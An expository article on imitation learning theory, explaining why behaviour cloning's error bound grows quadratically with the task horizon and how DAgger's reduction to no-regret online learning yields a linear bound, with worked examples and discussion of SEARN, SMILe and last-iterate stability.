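# Reducing Imitation Learning to No-Regret Online Learning: How Regret Bounds Become Mistake Bounds Linear in the Task Horizon

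## Why do an imitator's mistakes multiply over a long task?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to define with a formula. Driving is a common example, because nobody has a scoring rule for steering that covers every situation on the road. An engineer can instead record a driver and train a program to predict, from each camera image, how the driver steered.

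Prediction of this kind is ordinary machine learning, like sorting photographs into cats and dogs. But when the program drives the car, a steering mistake changes what the camera sees afterwards, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next. If the car drifts towards the verge, the program is more likely to make another mistake, because the human driver rarely went there and the recordings contain hardly any examples of what to do.

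Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) then introduced a training procedure, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. By treating training as a repeated game of prediction, they obtained a bound on the extra cost that can grow only in proportion to the length. The quadratic result needs only a few definitions and a short proof.

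### States, policies and costs

A *state*, written s, describes the situation at one moment fully enough that nothing earlier matters for what happens next. For the car, the state is its position on the road, its heading, its speed and what nearby traffic is doing, though the program may receive only a camera image of this. An *action*, written a, is what the controller does in that state. The Harvard lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) use a steering angle between −1 and 1 as the action. The argument below is simpler if the wheel has only a few settings, such as left, straight and right, so that two drivers either choose the same action or don't.

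A *policy*, or controller, π maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The *expert* π* is the policy to copy. Here it is the human driver, but in other tasks it may be a planning program or a larger model. The *horizon* T is the number of steps in one run. If the policy adjusts the steering wheel ten times a second, T is 100 for a ten-second drive and 36,000 for an hour-long one.

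The states a car meets depend on which policy drives it. Over many runs with policy π driving, the states at step t have distribution d_π^t. The average of these distributions over steps 1 to T is d_π, the *induced state distribution* of π. The recordings are samples from the expert's induced distribution, d_π*, but the trained policy π meets states drawn from d_π. This is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same.

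Next comes the thing that an engineer actually cares about. Let C(s, a) be the immediate cost of action a in state s, a number between 0 and 1. It might be 1 whenever the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise. Write C_π(s) for the expected cost of whatever π does in s. The total cost of a run is then

J(π) = Σ_{t=1..T} E_{s∼d_π^t}[C_π(s)] = T · E_{s∼d_π}[C_π(s)],

which lies somewhere between 0 and T.

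An imitation learner usually doesn't observe C, only the expert's actions, so it minimises a *surrogate loss* ℓ(s, π), which penalises π for differing from the expert in state s. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, the probability that π picks a different action from π* in s. Squared error and other smooth penalties are easier to minimise, and the theorem below also holds for them if they never fall below the 0–1 loss.

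*Behaviour cloning* is the direct approach. Fix a class Π of policies, for instance everything that one neural network can represent, and choose

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} E_{s∼d_π*}[ℓ(s, π)].

In practice an average over the recordings takes the place of the expectation. The expert drives, goes home, and answers no further questions.

### What a reduction promises

Suppose cloning goes well, and the program disagrees with the driver on only one in a thousand images from recordings not used in training. What can we conclude about how well it will drive?

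Learning theorists answer questions like this with a *reduction*, an argument that relates an unsolved problem to one with known methods, so that a guarantee for the second gives a guarantee for the first. The blog note *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* gives the usual form of such a guarantee. If the error on the type A subproblems is r, then the error on the original type B problem is at most f(r). Here type A is classifying the expert's actions and type B is driving.

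Because the argument treats the classifier as a black box, any better method for fitting images to steering angles improves the guarantee for the drive without a new proof. But the argument assumes that r is small without showing how to make it small, and the guarantee's usefulness depends on f. If f(r) is proportional to r, halving r halves f(r). If f multiplies r by a large number, though, even a classifier with a small r may guarantee very little about the drive.

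### The quadratic bound

For behaviour cloning, the number is T². Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that π disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε on the expert's own states, that is, E_{s∼d_π*}[ℓ(s, π)] = ε with the 0–1 loss. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Janson heads this theorem "IL is (almost) as easy as SL", meaning imitation learning and supervised learning, but the gap between them can be large. A classifier with an error rate of 0.001 makes 0.1 errors on average over a hundred unrelated photographs. Over a hundred steps of driving at the same error rate, the theorem guarantees only that the extra cost is at most 10 units.

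The proof compares two cars, one driven by the expert and the other by the learner. They start in the same place and encounter the same random events, such as gusts of wind and traffic. For simplicity, we assume the expert always does the same thing in the same state. As long as the learner has matched the expert at every step, both cars are in the same state and have accumulated the same penalties.

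Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from d_π*^t, the distribution of the expert's states at step t. The average of ε_1, …, ε_T is ε, so their sum is Tε.

If the cars first part at step i, they were together until then, so the learner is in the same state as the expert and picks a different action. The probability of this is at most ε_i. The cars could first part at any step up to t, so the probability that they have parted by step t is at most the sum ε_1 + … + ε_t.

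What does parting cost? The error rate ε describes the learner only on states that the expert visits, and after the split the learner may never see one of those again. The proof therefore assumes the worst, namely that from that step on the learner pays 1 at every step while the expert pays 0. The expected gap in cost at step t is then no larger than the probability that the cars have parted by step t. Summing over the run,

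J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_{t=1..T} (ε_1 + … + ε_t) = Σ_{i=1..T} (T − i + 1) ε_i ≤ T · Σ_{i=1..T} ε_i = T²ε.

The weight T − i + 1 in the middle expression is the number of steps that a mistake at step i can spoil, which falls from all T steps for a mistake at the first step to only one for a mistake at the last.

One factor of T thus comes from the number of steps at which the imitator can make a mistake, and the other from the number of remaining steps that the mistake can affect. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), a paper on evaluating robot controllers from old data, removes the second factor by adapting the proof to tasks such as grasping an object, where a run either succeeds or fails and any loss comes at the end. Deviating from the expert can then add at most 1 to the total loss, however early it happens, so the same argument gives a bound of Tε. Quadratic growth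 therefore requires a task in which an early mistake can keep adding loss at later steps.

Janson proves the theorem by another route, which tracks who finishes the run. The expert steers for the first t steps of a drive and the learner steers for the rest, so the learner drives throughout when t = 0 and the expert does when t = T. The proof moves the handover one step later at a time and adds up the changes in total cost. Each change compares two runs with the same past, in a state drawn from d_π*^t, and with the learner driving afterwards. They differ only in who chooses the action at step t. If the two choices agree, the cost stays the same. If they disagree, it changes by at most T − t + 1, the number of steps left. Adding up these limits gives the same bound as before. The pessimism comes from the T − t + 1 limit, which is so large because the learner has to drive on from wherever its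 own wrong action has put it, and nothing in the data limits how badly that may go.

### Two examples that reach the quadratic rate

Although the bound rests on pessimistic assumptions, two small examples show that it is tight up to a constant factor.

The older one is about sequences. Ross and colleagues report an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a program learns to predict the next output from the previous correct one and errs at a rate of ε. At test time the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be

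T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

Predicting a sequence of zeros and ones gives exactly this formula. Suppose the true sequence alternates (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and a program learns the rule "write the other symbol", which it misapplies with probability ε at each step. During training it always starts from the correct previous symbol, but in use it has only its own last output. If that output was wrong, applying the rule correctly produces another wrong symbol, and the program's output matches the true sequence again only after it misapplies the rule a second time.

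Let q_t be the probability that output t is wrong. An output is wrong either because the previous one was wrong and the program followed the rule, or because the previous one was right and the program slipped. So

q_t = (1 − ε) q_{t−1} + ε (1 − q_{t−1}), with q_0 = 0.

The solution is q_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing this from step 1 to step T gives the formula above. For small ε, the sum is close to εT(T + 1)/2, which is quadratic in T and about half of the bound. It is about half because the mistakes here are spread evenly over the run, so on average a mistake can affect only half of the run.

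With ε = 0.001 the numbers come out as follows.

| Steps T | Independent errors (Tε) | Kääriäinen's example | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Over a hundred steps, the program makes 47 times as many mistakes as its error rate would suggest if each step were independent, as in labeling separate photographs. By the hundredth step it is wrong about 9% of the time, although its rate of new slips is still one in a thousand. The bound becomes uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, here a thousand steps, because it then allows a mistake at every step.

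*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a harsher version, in which the learner never recovers from its first mistake. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, its first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it is then wrong on all T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of the products of these two quantities over t, which is at most of the order of T or T²ε, whichever is smaller. For a hundred steps and ε = 0.001 it is 4.9, slightly above Kääriäinen's 4.7, because a second error can't happen to correct the first.

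A driving program that takes its own previous action as an input can get stuck repeating a mistake, and several self-driving projects have run into this problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. Human drivers who are braking mostly go on braking, so repeating the previous action is almost always right in the recordings, and a program that learns to do this scores very well on held-out data. When it brakes once by mistake on the road, its previous-action input becomes BRAKE, so it brakes again.

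Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call this problem. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the program has mistaken an effect for a cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that these cases have no hidden cause, because the data include every relevant variable. Plain cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy class that contained the expert. They attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by finite data or a limited policy class. On their reading, the chain of zeros and ones is a fair simplified model of the braking car.

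The control example comes from Ross and Bagnell, and it closes the remaining factor of two. As Ross and colleagues quote it, the cloned policy in this example has a total cost of

J(π̂) = (1 − εT) J(π*) + T²ε.

We can read the formula as describing two possible outcomes. With probability 1 − εT, the run goes exactly as the expert's would. With probability εT, the learner immediately reaches a bad state and incurs the maximum total cost, T. If the expert's own cost is zero, the expected extra cost is εT × T = T²ε, so the bound holds with equality.

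Janson's slides work through a three-state example of the same kind, with rewards in place of costs. Every run begins in state s0. The expert's first action leads to s1, where each remaining step earns 1, so the expert collects T − 1. The other action leads to s2, which earns nothing. The learner chooses wrongly in s0 with probability Tε and behaves perfectly in s1. In s2 it picks the wrong action every time and stays there.

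On the expert's states, the learner's average error rate is only ε, because it errs with probability Tε at one step out of T and never at the others. This average leaves out its errors in s2, because the expert never enters s2 and no recording includes it. Yet the learner's expected reward is (1 − Tε)(T − 1), which is εT(T − 1) less than the expert's. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is 9.9, and the bound is 10.

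That average comes from nine runs in ten that are flawless and one that is a total loss, so an engineer who tried the car five times would have a better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### A worst case, not a forecast

The theorem gives T²ε as an upper bound on the number of errors a cloned policy will make, and the examples show that some policy with error rate ε reaches it. A particular cloned policy may make fewer. Neither the theorem nor the examples depend on how a policy came to have that error rate.

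Rajaraman and colleagues show that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, behaviour cloning learns a policy with no excess cost from a single recorded run of the expert. The quadratic loss in that example is incurred by a hypothetical learner that errs with probability ε for unspecified reasons. The tightness result therefore means that if only the error rate ε on the expert's states is known, no general bound better than T²ε is available, up to constants. Bounds based on the amount of data or the kind of loss the learner minimises can be better, and later work on cloning with the logarithmic loss removes the quadratic dependence on T under certain conditions. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that although solving the classification problem well is sufficient for imitating the expert well, imitation may be easier than classification.

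For a task with a finite number S of states and a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues show that cloning from n recorded runs reaches an expected error rate of order S/n. The theorem then gives an extra cost of order ST²/n, so a task twice as long needs four times as many recordings to keep the same guaranteed cost. According to the lecture slides *Imitation Learning*, from a University of Washington course on robot autonomy, a robot that performs well in a video may have needed "a quadratic amount of data".

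According to the same slides, cloning sometimes works anyway, as it did for NVIDIA's self-driving car in 2016. It works, for example, if the learner meets no state more than k times as often as the expert does, for some moderate k. The learner's error rate on its own states is then at most kε, so over a run of T steps it disagrees with the expert at most kTε times on average, which is linear in T. In the three-state example no finite k exists, because the expert never visits s2 and the learner sometimes does. The condition on k is also a reason to disturb the steering while the human drives, so that the recordings include some recoveries. The slides cite Laskey and colleagues (2017) for this technique, which depends on the human being able to drive well despite the disturbances.

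Spencer and colleagues sort tasks by difficulty. In the easy ones, the policy class contains the expert, so enough data drives ε towards zero, and T²ε with it. They found that the field's standard benchmarks were of this kind and that plain cloning did excellently on them. They consider real driving harder. In the hardest tasks, no available policy can match the expert everywhere, and the expert never visits some of the states that the learner will reach. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable unless the learner can query the expert further.

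The theorem's meaning depends on whose states are used to measure the error rate ε. Ross and colleagues state the theorem with ε measured on the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues restate it with the learner's state distribution instead, which changes the claim considerably. If ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, the expected number of disagreements in a run is, by definition, T · E_{s∼d_π}[ℓ(s, π)] = Tε, which is linear in T.

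So the policy to look for is the one with the lowest error rate on the states that it brings about itself. Ross and colleagues write this goal as

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} E_{s∼d_π}[ℓ(s, π)],

which differs from behaviour cloning by a single asterisk in the subscript. It is a much nastier problem. The dynamics of a car in traffic are too complex to calculate, so the only way to sample d_π is to let π drive. Every adjustment to π changes the states on which one has to judge it. And even if the loss is convex in every single state, meaning bowl-shaped, so that downhill steps lead to the best policy for that state, the objective as a whole is not, because the weight on each state moves with the policy.

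## How does a regret bound become a bound on the controller's own mistakes?

The states a policy visits can be collected only after it has been trained on other states. The first methods to address this kept the two sets of states similar, either by training one time step at a time or by changing the policy very slowly. DAgger lets the policy change freely between training rounds and uses a result from online learning to bound the average loss.

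### Three earlier remedies

*Forward training*, which Ross and Bagnell introduced, gives every time step its own policy. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) describes it as a loop. At first the expert controls all T steps, and the engineer trains π_1 on the expert's actions at step 1. Then π_1 takes over step 1, and the states it leads to are the training data for π_2. In iteration t, the engineer runs π_1 to π_{t−1}, asks the expert what to do in the states reached at step t, and trains π_t on the answers.

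When π_t is trained, the policies that determine its states are already fixed, so it trains on the same distribution of states that it will act on in use. Apart from sampling error, the expected number of mistakes in a run is the sum of the T training error rates, which is Tε if they average ε.

The method requires T separate policies, one for each time step. A car that adjusts its steering ten times a second needs 36,000 of them for an hour's drive, and the policy for step 20,000 isn't trained on data from step 19,999, even though the road is almost identical. Ross and colleagues add that the engineer can't stop training early, because the expert still controls the remaining steps until the last iteration is over. The method doesn't apply to tasks with no fixed length.

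SEARN uses one policy for all steps. Daumé III, Langford and Marcu introduced it in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) to predict outputs with many interdependent parts, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. The program predicts the parts one at a time, so an early error affects later predictions, as in driving. The correct labels of the training sentences serve as the expert, since they determine the best next choice at any point.

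SEARN begins with a policy h that simply follows this expert. In each iteration it runs h on the training examples. At every state along the way it tries each possible action, completes the run with h, and records how much worse the final output is than with the best action. A new classifier h' learns from these costs. The next policy is a random mixture of the new and the old,

h ← βh' + (1 − β)h,

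which means that at every single decision the program uses h' with probability β and the old h otherwise. After many iterations the expert's share of the decisions is tiny, and SEARN removes it.

The weight β has to be small because h' has learned only from states that h reaches. The first time h' acts in a run, it is in such a state, but that action may lead it to act again in a state unlike any in its training data. The probability that h' acts two or more times in a run is at most β²T²/2, and the proof assumes the maximum loss whenever this happens. To keep the total penalty small, the theorem sets β = 1/T³ and requires 2T³ ln T iterations. For a sequence of 100 steps, β is one in a million and training takes about 9.2 million iterations, each with a new classifier. Daumé III and colleagues call these values pessimistic, and in practice they choose β and the stopping point using held-out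 data.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), also by Ross and Bagnell, applies the same idea to imitation learning. It is simpler, because the expert only has to name the right action in each state and nobody needs to try out the others. After n iterations the policy is

π_n = (1 − α)^n π* + α Σ_{j=1..n} (1 − α)^(j−1) π̂_j,

where π̂_j is a policy trained on the states that the previous mixture π_{j−1} induced. As in SEARN, the random choice takes place afresh at every step, and the final mixture leaves out the expert. With α of order 1/T² and a number of iterations of order T² log T, the extra cost grows almost linearly in T for some classes of problems.

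The weights in this formula are a little odd because the largest goes to the first policy, π̂_1, which learns from the expert's own states and is therefore exactly what behaviour cloning would produce. With α = 0.1 and 20 iterations, π̂_1 chooses about 11% of the final controller's actions, while π̂_20, trained on the most relevant states, chooses about 1.5%. Ross and colleagues object to such mixtures because some of the policies are worse than others and the resulting controller may be unstable. In a car, the controller would choose at random among the twenty policies ten times a second, and it would choose the weakest most often.

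### Training as an online game

Online learning studies prediction in rounds without the usual assumption that all data come from one fixed distribution. In round i, the learner commits to a policy π_i from the class Π and then sees the loss function ℓ_i, which assigns a loss to every policy in Π. The learner incurs the loss ℓ_i(π_i) and uses what it has seen so far to choose π_{i+1}. The loss functions may change in any way from round to round, and an adversary may even choose them.

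A low total loss is too much to ask for in this setting, since an adversary could pick losses that are high for every policy. Theorists instead compare the learner with the single policy that would have done best over all N rounds. That policy's average loss is the *hindsight loss*,

ε_N = min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} ℓ_i(π),

and the learner's *average regret* is the difference

γ_N = (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} ℓ_i(π_i) − ε_N.

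A learner has *no regret* if γ_N tends to zero or below as N grows. γ_N can be negative because the learner may change its policy between rounds, while the policy it is compared with is fixed. A learner with no regret may still have a high loss if every fixed policy does too.

To turn imitation into such a game, Ross and colleagues choose the loss function

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s∼d_{π_i}}[ℓ(s, π)].

Suppose the third policy, π_3, drives the car and meets 1,000 states, and the expert records the right action for each. For any policy π in the class, we can count the states where its action differs from the expert's, without letting it drive. That count divided by 1,000 is an estimate of ℓ_3(π).

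The formula involves two policies. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, write the loss as F(π', π), where π' generates the states and π chooses actions in them. Their loss is more general and includes DAgger's as a special case. In this notation, ℓ_i(π) is F(π_i, π). Behaviour cloning minimises F(π*, π), the loss on the expert's states. We want to minimise the on-policy loss L(π) = F(π, π), where the same policy generates the states and chooses the actions.

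### DAgger as Follow-the-Leader

Perhaps the most obvious strategy for an online game is *Follow-the-Leader*, which always plays the policy with the lowest total loss so far:

π_{n+1} = argmin_{π∈Π} Σ_{i=1..n} ℓ_i(π).

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, looks at first like something else, a recipe for collecting data. Without the optional help from the expert at the wheel, its steps are these:

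1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any policy in Π as π_1.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for i = 1, 2, …, N.
4. Let π_i control one or more runs of T steps.
5. Ask the expert for the right action π*(s) in every state s that π_i met, and call the resulting pairs D_i.
6. Add D_i to D.
7. Train π_{i+1} on the whole of D.
8. Return whichever of π_1, …, π_N does best in validation.

In step 5, π_i steers, and the expert only labels each view with the steering angle a good driver would choose. If π_i drifts onto the verge, the car stays there until π_i steers it back onto the road, so the dataset gains a series of labeled views from the verge.

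The average loss of a policy π on D_i estimates ℓ_i(π), because D_i consists of states that π_i induced. If every round contributes the same number of states, the policy with the lowest loss on the pooled data D also has the lowest sum of these estimates. An ordinary supervised learner that minimises its training loss on D in step 7 therefore plays Follow-the-Leader, without any special online algorithm. With a finite number of runs, the estimates contain sampling error, which needs a separate term in the bound.

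SMILe trains each new policy only on the latest states and has to keep all the old policies so that the overall behaviour changes slowly. DAgger instead keeps the old data and completely replaces the previous policy with the new one. It therefore produces a single controller, which always does the same thing in the same state if the class Π consists of deterministic policies.

The general algorithm of Ross and colleagues also lets the expert choose some of the actions in step 4, usually all of them in the first round, because early policies may spend time in states that a better policy would never enter. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the expert's share of the actions does.

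How low is the regret of Follow-the-Leader? The standard result requires the loss to be *strongly convex*, which means that, as a function of the policy's parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. Let κ be the minimum curvature and G the maximum slope. Cheng and Boots give the bound

γ_N ≤ (G²/2κ) · (ln N + 1)/N,

and a short proof. The total regret is the sum, over all rounds n, of the amount by which π_n falls short of π_{n+1} on the first n losses. The policy π_n was the best one for the first n − 1 losses, so their sum is flat at that point, and any slope in the new total comes from the newest loss alone. That slope is at most G. The total of n losses has curvature of at least nκ, and a function with slope G and curvature nκ lies at most G²/(2nκ) above its minimum. Adding this up over the rounds gives G²/(2κ) times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, a sum that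 is no larger than ln N + 1, and dividing by N gives the average.

The hundredth batch of data is only a hundredth of the dataset, so it can't change the best policy much. Any other online algorithm with vanishing regret could be used in step 7, and the argument below would still hold. Ross and colleagues concede that vanishing regret is a stronger requirement than that of SEARN and SMILe, which need only a good classifier. Practical policy classes may not meet it, since the loss of a neural network, for example, isn't convex in its parameters.

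### The derivation

The connection between the game and the controller takes three short steps.

To begin with, put π_i into its own loss function. By definition,

ℓ_i(π_i) = E_{s∼d_{π_i}}[ℓ(s, π_i)] = L(π_i).

So the learner's loss in round i is the on-policy loss of π_i. The two are exactly equal, with no assumption about how cars or roads behave, because Ross and colleagues chose ℓ_i to make them equal. If ℓ_i used the expert's states instead of π_i's, the game would still be a valid online game, but its losses would not be directly connected to what happens when the policy drives.

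The lowest of N numbers is never above their average, so at least one policy π̂ among those played has an on-policy loss no higher than the average over the sequence.

Finally, that average equals ε_N + γ_N, because this is how we defined regret. Putting the steps together,

L(π̂) = min_i L(π_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} L(π_i) = (1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} ℓ_i(π_i) = ε_N + γ_N.

If we know only an upper bound on the regret, such as the one for Follow-the-Leader, we can substitute it for γ_N, and the last equals sign becomes "at most".

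The left-hand side is a loss per step. To get a total for the run, suppose the task cost never exceeds the surrogate loss in any state, as when the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert. Then

J(π̂) = T · E_{s∼d_π̂}[C_π̂(s)] ≤ T · L(π̂) ≤ Tε_N + Tγ_N.

For other costs, such as time spent outside the lane, the bound needs another factor for how much damage one wrong action can do.

The proof has no T² term because d_π̂ already includes the states that follow a mistake. If one wrong turn of the wheel leads to fifty more, L(π̂) includes all fifty-one. In the proof for behaviour cloning, the error rate covered only the expert's states, so that proof counts every step after the first mistake as a mistake too.

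The second term, Tγ_N, can even stop growing. Ignoring the logarithm, Follow-the-Leader has an average regret of at most c/N for some constant c. With as many rounds as the run has steps, N = T, this is c/T, and

Tγ_N ≤ T · c/T = c.

Since the regret actually contains a logarithm, N has to be somewhat larger than T. A longer task then needs more rounds of training, but regret's contribution to the number of mistakes stays at c whether a run has a hundred steps or ten thousand. The main result of Ross and colleagues is therefore that, for large enough N, some policy in the sequence has an on-policy loss of at most ε_N + O(1/T), and hence a total cost of at most Tε_N + O(1), where the O(1) term doesn't grow with T. If the number of rounds stays fixed, the regret term grows only linearly with T.

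In the conference version, the fourth line of Ross and colleagues' proof of Theorem 4.1 mistakenly uses the minimum of the summed losses instead of the minimum of their average. The last line restores the missing factor of 1/N, and the theorem is correct.

### Four rounds in numbers

Suppose DAgger trains a driving policy for four rounds and T is 100. The second column below gives each policy's loss on the states it visits, and the third gives the loss on those same states of the fixed policy that does best over all four rounds.

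| Round | Loss of π_i on its own states | Loss of the best fixed policy there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The hindsight loss ε_4 is 0.05 and the average regret γ_4 is 0.08. The bound for a hundred steps is 100 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.08 = 13 mistakes, so at least one of the four policies makes at most 13. Three of them do, and the best, π_4, makes 4 mistakes.

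π_4 has a lower loss (0.04) than the "best" fixed policy (0.05) because the two losses are measured on different states. The 0.05 includes states from round 1, when a poor policy took the car to many awkward places that π_4 seldom reaches.

Most of the regret also comes from round 1, and its effect on the average shrinks with further training. If DAgger runs for twelve more rounds and every new policy has an error rate of 0.04, the average error rate over all sixteen rounds falls to 0.0625. The bound then falls from 13 mistakes to about 6, although no new policy is better than π_4.

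An engineer can estimate the average in the second column directly. Each batch D_i consists of states that π_i has just visited, labeled with the expert's answers. Because π_i hasn't yet trained on any of them, its error rate on D_i is a fair estimate of L(π_i). Averaging these rates gives the bound without knowing ε_N or γ_N separately. Theory is needed to predict beforehand that the average will fall.

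### Which policy to keep

The derivation shows that the sequence contains a good policy, but the engineer still has to find it. DAgger's step 8 does this by validation, driving with each candidate and comparing the results, which requires additional data. Cheng and Boots point out that one must either collect plenty of data in every round or store all the policies for a large final test. If each round provides m samples, they put the error from picking the wrong policy at order 1/m, and more rounds don't reduce it.

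There is a way round the search. Ross and colleagues note in a footnote that one can draw a policy from the sequence at random, each with probability 1/N, and use it for a whole run. Its expected on-policy loss is

(1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} L(π_i) = ε_N + γ_N,

the same quantity that bounds the best policy. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, state their general version of the reduction in this form, as a guarantee on the expected cost of a policy drawn uniformly from the sequence.

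The bound is on the expected number of mistakes, and a single draw can do worse. In the example, a randomly drawn policy makes 13 mistakes on average, but the actual controller makes 30, 12, 6 or 4. Because losses can't be negative, at most half of the policies in any sequence can have a loss of twice the average or more. An engineer who draws several policies and tests each one will soon find one that is not much worse than average.

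The program must also draw the policy only once per run. If it drew a new policy at every step, as SEARN and SMILe do, the car would visit states from the distribution that the mixture of policies produces. None of the losses in the average is measured on that distribution, so the equation above would no longer apply.

### Why the circle does no harm

DAgger keeps the circular dependence between policy and data, because the states in step 4 come from π_i and then influence π_{i+1} in step 7.

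An online learner commits to its policy before the loss function appears. Once π_i has driven, its states are fixed, and ℓ_i is an ordinary function that we can evaluate for any policy. The regret bound does not depend on where ℓ_i came from, because the proof for Follow-the-Leader used only the slope and curvature of the losses. The proof therefore covers losses that an adversary picks after seeing π_i, and so also covers losses that π_i itself brings about.

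The comparison with the best fixed policy avoids the circularity too. To calculate ε_N, we look for the policy that does best on the states that π_1, …, π_N have already visited. That policy never drives, so we don't have to work out which states it would have visited. In Cheng and Boots's notation, each round involves only F(π_i, π) with the first argument held fixed, and this is convex in π whenever the surrogate loss is. The troublesome function is F(π, π), in which both arguments vary together, and we only need to record its value after each drive.

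Cheng and Boots observe that the algorithm has no information about how F changes with the policy in its first argument, and that even small improvements to such functions are intractable (NP-hard) in general. According to them, a guarantee is possible only because the analysis assumes that some policy in the class does well on whatever mixture of states training produces, meaning that ε_N is small. If no policy in the class does, the bound still holds but may be too large to be useful.

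### The last policy

Many engineers skip the validation and the random draw and use the last policy trained. Cheng and Boots cite two robotics papers that report good results with this approach. The last policy has learned from all the data, so one would expect it to be the best. That reasoning would be sound in ordinary supervised learning, where every batch comes from the same distribution.

The derivation doesn't show that the last policy meets the bound, because the average loss is the same in any order. If the losses in the example had been 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.30, with the same hindsight loss, the bound would still be 13 mistakes, but the last policy would make 30. Even over a hundred rounds, with losses between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.01, the last policy could be wrong at every step if the other ninety-nine were never wrong.

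After four rounds, the last policy that step 7 produces is π_5. How well it will do on its own states is unknown until it drives, because π_1 to π_4 generated all the states in its training data. It is still an especially tempting choice, since it minimises the loss on the pooled data and is therefore the best fixed policy in the table, with a training loss of 0.05.

Cheng and Boots construct a small example in which the learner gets steadily worse with training. A run has two steps, and the state is a single number. The first state is s_1 = 0, and the first action a_1 leads to s_2 = θ · a_1 for some fixed θ. The expert always chooses an action equal to the current state. The only cost is (s_2 − a_2)², the squared difference between the learner's second action and the expert's. Each of the learner's policies must play the same number x at both steps, so its cost is (θ − 1)²x². The best choice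 is x = 0, which has no cost.

Now let θ be 10 and start slightly wrong, with x_1 = 1. The first run reaches the state 10, where the expert would play 10. The best fit to this data is x_2 = 10, but playing 10 at the first step leads to the state 100. The best fit to 10 and 100 is their average, so x_3 = 55, and the next state is 550. The first four policies are 1, 10, 55 and 220, and the cost rises from 81 in the first round to almost four million in the fourth. Each new policy is the best fit to what the expert would have done in the earlier runs, but it leads to a state far from the ones those runs reached. DAgger would normally also count the first step's disagreement with the expert, which slows the growth to 1, 5, 15, 35 but doesn't stop it.

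The theorem still holds in this example. The first policy is the best one played, and its cost is below the average, which is over a million. Costs here have no upper limit, and the hindsight loss is very large because no single number fits the states 10, 100, 550 and 2,200, even though the class contains a perfect policy. Cheng and Boots add that the policies can get worse from one round to the next even when the hindsight loss is bounded.

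With θ = 0.5 the same procedure gives 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, and approaches zero. Cheng and Boots prove that this pattern is general, with θ as a stability constant. It measures how strongly the loss depends on the policy that generates the states, relative to how sharply the loss curves around the best response to those states. If θ is below 1, the sequence of policies always converges, and they derive a bound on the performance of the last one. If θ is above 1, the sequence may diverge, as it does here with the larger θ. They restore stability by adding a regularisation term to the training objective, so that an engineer can keep the last policy without searching through the others.

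## When do few disagreements with the expert mean a low task cost?

The bound ε_N + γ_N limits how often a controller disagrees with the expert on the states it reaches itself, but a passenger cares whether the car stays on the road. One wrong turn on a mountain road can be fatal, even though a hundred slightly late lane changes may do no harm.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives an example in which a policy rarely disagrees with the expert but has a high task cost. After a car goes over a cliff, a policy can easily match the expert, who would just keep the wheel straight. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each step off the road has a cost of 1. A policy that steers over the edge at step 1 and agrees with the expert for the other 99 steps has an on-policy loss of 0.01 but a total cost of 100. Another policy that brakes a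 moment late once per run has the same loss and may have no task cost.

### What one wrong action can cost

To tell these two policies apart, we need to measure how an action affects the rest of the run. The expert's *cost-to-go*, written Q_k(s, a), is the expected total cost over k steps if the car starts in state s, takes action a, and the expert controls the remaining k − 1 steps. Q_k(s, π) is the same quantity when policy π chooses the first action. At step t of a run, k is T − t + 1.

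The difference Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, π*) is the task cost added by taking action a once and then letting the expert take over. If jerking the wheel sends the car off the road and the expert needs five steps to bring it back, the difference is 5.

The *recoverability constant* u is an upper limit on this damage:

Q_{T−t+1}(s, a) − Q_{T−t+1}(s, π*) ≤ u

for every step t, every action a, and every state s that the learner can reach at that step. Later papers, including the one by Li and Zhang, call this condition μ-recoverability. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) explains a small u as the absence of any "car crash" from which even the expert couldn't recover during the rest of the run.

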